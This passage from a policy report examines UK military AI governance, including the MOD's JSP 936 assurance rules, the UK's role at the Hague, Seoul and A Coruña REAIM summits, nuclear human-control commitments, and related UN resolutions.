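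The committee asked the government to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government answered that, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", it would keep human political control of the UK's nuclear weapons at all times. It said it was encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same, but did not explain why it preferred this to a ban.

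The UK's promise rules out a machine that decides to launch, but it does not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack. A prime minister in full control could therefore still act on a false warning. The passage that the United States dropped from the Declaration came closer to addressing this problem because it also covered actions critical to *informing* a decision.

### The MOD's rules for dependable AI

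The government told the Lords in February 2024 that it would shortly publish rules for putting its principles into practice. The Ministry of Defence published them that November as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. In JSP 936, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

JSP 936 requires teams to show that a system works across the full range of conditions it was designed for, including unusual cases, and that it behaves safely outside those conditions. After retraining a model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. JSP 936 is firmer and more detailed than the Declaration on both retraining and deactivation.

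Each major MOD organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance. The most serious ethical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary for approval, or in exceptional cases to ministers, while minor ones stay within the organisation. Teams rate the risk that would remain if their planned controls worked as intended. An overconfident team could therefore underrate the risk of a dangerous system and keep the decision at too low a level.

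The rules also affect AUKUS. Before the UK uses an ally's model, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The requirement is weaker when the UK shares its own model, as the officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with that policy.

The MOD gave itself considerable flexibility in JSP 936. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing and managing the extra risk. Teams must monitor AI in use "at an appropriate rate", a phrase that the Center for Strategic and International Studies highlights in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The think tank warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use as conditions change. Outsiders also cannot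 easily check how teams judge ethical risk, because the toolkit for judging it, in the second part of JSP 936, is not currently public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams made with Dstl's help.

Work on applying the rules began before they were published. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the furthest ahead, and they briefed the ethics panel on their progress in May 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) also record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free", because it needs money for training, skills and technical checks.

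By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated a senior officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the work as at a "formative stage", and every organisation's statement gave a shortage of suitably qualified people as the main problem. The report is the nearest thing to the public information that the Declaration calls for. It openly describes the staffing shortage, but gives no figures for how many systems the MOD had assessed, exempted from a requirement or withdrawn.

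A smaller gap came to light in November 2026 after a freedom of information request. The MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). JSP 936 requires staff to label products made with AI, but exempts common office tools where the risk is low. The lack of a central record makes compliance harder to check, but does not prove that anyone broke the rules.

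### The 2026 calls for guardrails

In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (October 2026), Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson argued that the UK was investing in military AI faster than it was making it safe. They called for mandatory testing, openness about implementation and a stronger British effort to shape international governance. The new partnership with the United States prompted the article, as did an August agreement that lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. They also warned that dependence on American technology brought risks, at a time when some British policymakers already doubted whether the United States was a reliable ally.

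They base part of their case on other countries' wars, citing allegations that an American strike in Iran hit a school after an algorithm identified it from outdated data and human overseers missed the error. The example is not direct evidence about British systems, but it illustrates why having a person in the process is not enough, which is also the reason for the Declaration's measure on training.

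The government does not appear to have answered the article directly, but its position is clear from earlier statements. In 2024 it agreed that military AI needs rigorous testing, said that the MOD already had robust procedures, and called the UK "a leading nation in terms of transparency" on military AI. However, in February 2026 Luke Pollard refused to discuss the performance of individual projects.

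The UK's written rules already make testing mandatory, but the MOD writes those rules, decides when a team may depart from them and keeps most of the results to itself. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence also criticises secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), he criticises the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. The Declaration asks states to consider using AI to protect civilians better, but without such records the MOD would struggle to show that AI was doing so.

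The MOD could publish some of this information, such as how many systems it has exempted from a testing requirement or taken out of use, without telling an enemy how to defeat any of them.

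## What did the UK do at the three REAIM summits?

The UK took part in all three REAIM summits and endorsed the text from each. Its role was most visible in 2024, when it co-hosted the Seoul summit. It was least visible in 2026, when the UK endorsed a text that the United States had declined to endorse.

| Summit | Outcome text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Known UK delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
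| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Air Vice-Marshal David Arthurton, Stephen Lillie |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Lord Coaker, Paul Lincoln |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | None named publicly |

### The Hague, February 2023

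The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Dutch government. The Call to Action asked for little beyond giving the responsible use of military AI a higher political priority. The Dutch also announced a Global Commission of experts to clarify what counts as military AI and how governments could control it. The United States launched its Political Declaration at the summit.

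Sources differ on how many states took part, partly because they count different things. The Ministry of Defence recorded about 80 nations. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted more than 80 countries, but its figure covered companies and academics as well as governments. Fewer states endorsed the text. Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, gives a figure of around 60. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, gives more than 50.

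The fullest account of the UK's part is a record of the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel from April 2023. Arthurton, the MOD's director of strategy and military digitisation, told the panel that he had gone to the first summit with Lillie, of the Foreign Office, to present the UK as a "thoughtful, leading voice". They held a workshop on British policy, based on the five ethical principles. Sixty people attended, filling the room, and a lively debate followed. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a panel member, mentioned Spanish and Italian articles about the UK's approach.

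The government later claimed a "prominent role" for the UK at the summit, but Arthurton's account suggests a smaller one. The workshop was a success, but it reached only about 3% of the delegates, and he described the Call to Action as Dutch-led. The Ministry of Defence blacked out the lines after his mention of the two declarations, so outsiders can't tell whether British officials helped to draft either one or had doubts about them.

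Reputation was clearly part of the purpose. Officials were considering showing off the UK's thinking further with a display of its progress "one year on" from its 2022 policy. Damian Parmenter, the senior official who chaired the meeting, said the UK wanted to be a "thought leader" on the subject.

### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries ran the second summit, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the UK as co-hosts. More than 2,000 people registered. Over 90 states sent representatives to the ministerial roundtable, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Participants from 96 countries attended the opening, according to *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (Singapore's Ministry of Defence, 2024).

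None of the governments explained publicly what co-hosting involved. Singapore and Kenya had each held a regional consultation earlier in the year, where officials from neighbouring states discussed military AI. The consultation for Europe and North America took place online, and the UK does not appear to have hosted a meeting like those in Singapore and Kenya.

At the opening session, defence ministers led the delegations of the other three co-hosts. Paul Lincoln, the MOD's Second Permanent Secretary, led the UK delegation, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, spoke for all four co-hosts. Co-hosting therefore seems to have been more a public sign of support than a share in running the summit, although British officials may have done more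 in private.

Lord Coaker, who had become a defence minister that July, also attended. Asian Lite's *Boost for Indo-Pacific security cooperation as Coaker visits region* (2024) appears to reproduce the MOD's announcement of his trip. In the remarks it quotes, Coaker called British security "inextricably linked to stability in the Indo-Pacific" and spoke of standing up for international laws and norms, but did not mention AI. He gave a speech on defence innovation at the Seoul Defence Dialogue, a separate event. No speech by Coaker or Lincoln to the summit appears to be public.

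The UK, the United States, Australia and Japan were among the 61 states that supported the Blueprint for Action, according to The Readable's *Full statement* (2024). China was not among them, although it had endorsed the Call to Action the year before.

The Blueprint is longer and more specific than the Call to Action. Its 20 paragraphs, set out in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), cover the effects of AI on international security, responsible use, and future governance. States agreed that humans remain accountable for what military AI does and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. They also agreed to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in developing and using military AI, with suitable measures for human judgement and control over the use of force.

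This wording is close to the UK's standard of context-appropriate human involvement and, like that standard, sets no minimum. Another paragraph says that work on responsible AI can go on alongside research and innovation without holding them back. That would also have suited the MOD, which wanted ethical rules that enable adoption.

The passage on nuclear weapons is more clearly connected to the UK. It restored, almost word for word, the commitment to human control that the United States had cut from the Political Declaration. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that the UK, France and the United States had already made that commitment in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

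In Seoul, dozens of other governments accepted wording that the UK had helped propose. That wording is broader than the UK government's promise to the House of Lords of human political control.

### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised the third summit, on 4 and 5 February, after a delay of some months. More than 1,500 people registered, and over 80 delegations came from countries and international organisations, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's announcement, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). The announcement does not name a British delegate, and no other public record appears to identify one. A minister's attendance would probably have been publicly recorded, so the UK may have sent only officials.

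The UK endorsed the outcome text, Pathways to Action, before the summit ended. RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*, citing Reuters, listed the UK among the first 35 signatories, out of 85 countries attending. More governments joined after the summit. The total had reached 40 by late February, when RSIS published its commentary. By July, the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45 names, including the UK and Australia. That was still about a quarter fewer than in Seoul.

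Pathways to Action deals more with procedure than the earlier texts did. In the version that REAIM published, states and others are invited to:

- keep audit trails and documents throughout a system's life, with a way to report incidents and learn from them;
- give staff a structured period to get used to a system before they use it in operations;
- tie each system to the defined uses for which engineers have tested it;
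- appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- share suitable information on oversight and legal reviews, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, so that an AI error does not escalate a conflict.

The text also warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, up to and including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

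The endorsing states agreed that AI systems used to advise commanders should support human judgement, not replace it. The right degree of human involvement depends on the setting, the task, the technology and human factors such as fatigue. The UK has argued for much the same approach since 2022, though no public evidence shows that British officials wrote the passage on human control.

The MOD's own rules, JSP 936, already covered much of this. The UK would have to do more to follow the suggestions about incident reports, visits between countries and crisis communication, but these are loosely worded. States need only "consider" crisis communication, and may withhold information for national security reasons.

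The A Coruña text leaves out the nuclear passage from Seoul. The Global Commission's report, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), published five months before the summit, went further than that passage and proposed a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also proposed a permanent forum for talks and a central network of experts. The states in A Coruña took up none of these proposals. The British Foreign Office took part in or supported the commission's activities, but that does not mean it agreed with the recommendations. A binding nuclear agreement would conflict with the UK's stated preference for norms.

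### Why did Washington decline?

The US government does not appear to have publicly explained its refusal. Several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants responsible limits but fears being bound by them while its adversaries are not.

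None of these people spoke for the US government. The content of the text is at best a partial explanation, because the United States had proposed several of the same measures in the Political Declaration. The change of administration in January 2025 is a more likely cause. The *Submission by the United States of America* to the United Nations, written that year, called for a "realistic appraisal" of military AI, which suggests some impatience with how other governments were discussing it.

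Two of the three AUKUS partners, the UK and Australia, have endorsed Pathways to Action, but the United States has not. This need not disrupt joint AUKUS trials, since each country applies its own rules. But if British officials want, say, an incident-reporting system for a shared model, they can't point their American colleagues to a REAIM commitment to have one.

### From the summits to the United Nations

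The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly. They sponsored resolution 79/239 in 2024 and resolution 80/58 in 2025, both on military AI and international security. The UK welcomed the first as an opportunity to discuss more than autonomous weapons and co-sponsored the second, as it announced in *Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures* (2025).

Under the first resolution, the Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* describes the resulting report, A/80/78, as the first by a Secretary-General on AI in the military domain. The report contains replies from 31 member states. The contents list of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its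 implications* (2025) shows that they include the UK, China, Russia, India, Iran and Israel. None of the last five has endorsed Pathways to Action.

The UK government's reply, *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges*, is the most detailed public statement of what the UK tells other governments about military AI. It argues that better surveillance could help planners spare civilians, that autonomous machines could clear unexploded bombs, and that AI could help monitor arms control agreements. It also warns that a rush for advantage could lead countries to use AI unsafely, that faster operations could leave people too little time to understand what is happening, that operators could trust a system too much, and that an adversary could misread a machine's behaviour as a deliberate attack.

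Two of the reply's suggestions fit poorly with British policy elsewhere. The UK called for universally agreed terminology, although the year before it had refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. It also listed "arms control agreements that reflect the impact of military AI" among measures worth discussing. Yet in December 2025 a Foreign Office minister, Baroness Chapman, told Parliament that existing humanitarian law was robust and that talks should focus on norms (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2025). The two positions are just about compatible, since arms control can cover things the law of war does not, but the UK has not said what kind of agreement it means.

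The UK was more guarded on nuclear weapons. In 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command and control systems. The resolution demands human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and urges nuclear states to ensure that no system can start a decision to use the weapons by itself. *First Committee Monitor*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, notes that the resolution does not necessarily rule out AI in these systems.

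Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS, so the UK did not support it. In the RSIS commentary, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu attribute this to an unwillingness to accept outside conditions on nuclear arsenals. That reading is plausible for the UK, because the demand itself is close to what the UK had promised in 2022 and endorsed in Seoul.

### Do voluntary texts delay binding law?

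Supporters of a treaty object that such summits take up diplomats' time and let governments appear active while avoiding binding rules. Baroness Chapman's answer to a member of the Lords gives this objection some support. Asked what plans the government had to start talks on rules for AI comparable to the Geneva Conventions, she named none and pointed out that the UK was already involved in a number of international discussions.

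Defenders of voluntary texts reply that these texts bring in states that would reject a treaty. The Hague was their best example, because both the United States and China endorsed the Call to Action. The UK is another example, because it opposes new prohibitions on weapons and might have made no commitment without a voluntary text.

This reply has become weaker with each summit. China dropped out in 2024 and the United States in 2026, as the texts grew more detailed. The added detail may have reduced support, but relations between the major powers also worsened at the same time, and three summits are too few to separate the two causes.

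The charge of delay is hard to prove as well. UN talks on autonomous weapons continued throughout, and opposition from powerful states, including the UK, is a much more obvious obstacle to a treaty than REAIM. Some observers have suggested the reverse, that the newer UN process drew governments away from the summit in A Coruña. Harjani and Liu reject this because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both. That shows what the two sponsors intended, but other governments might still prefer to put their effort into the UN.

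The REAIM and UN tracks now overlap a good deal. Resolution 80/58 provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), called for more coherence between REAIM and the growing UN work. The A Coruña summit ended without naming a host for a fourth summit. If there is one, Harjani and Liu argue that governments should stop negotiating new documents and put the existing ones into practice.
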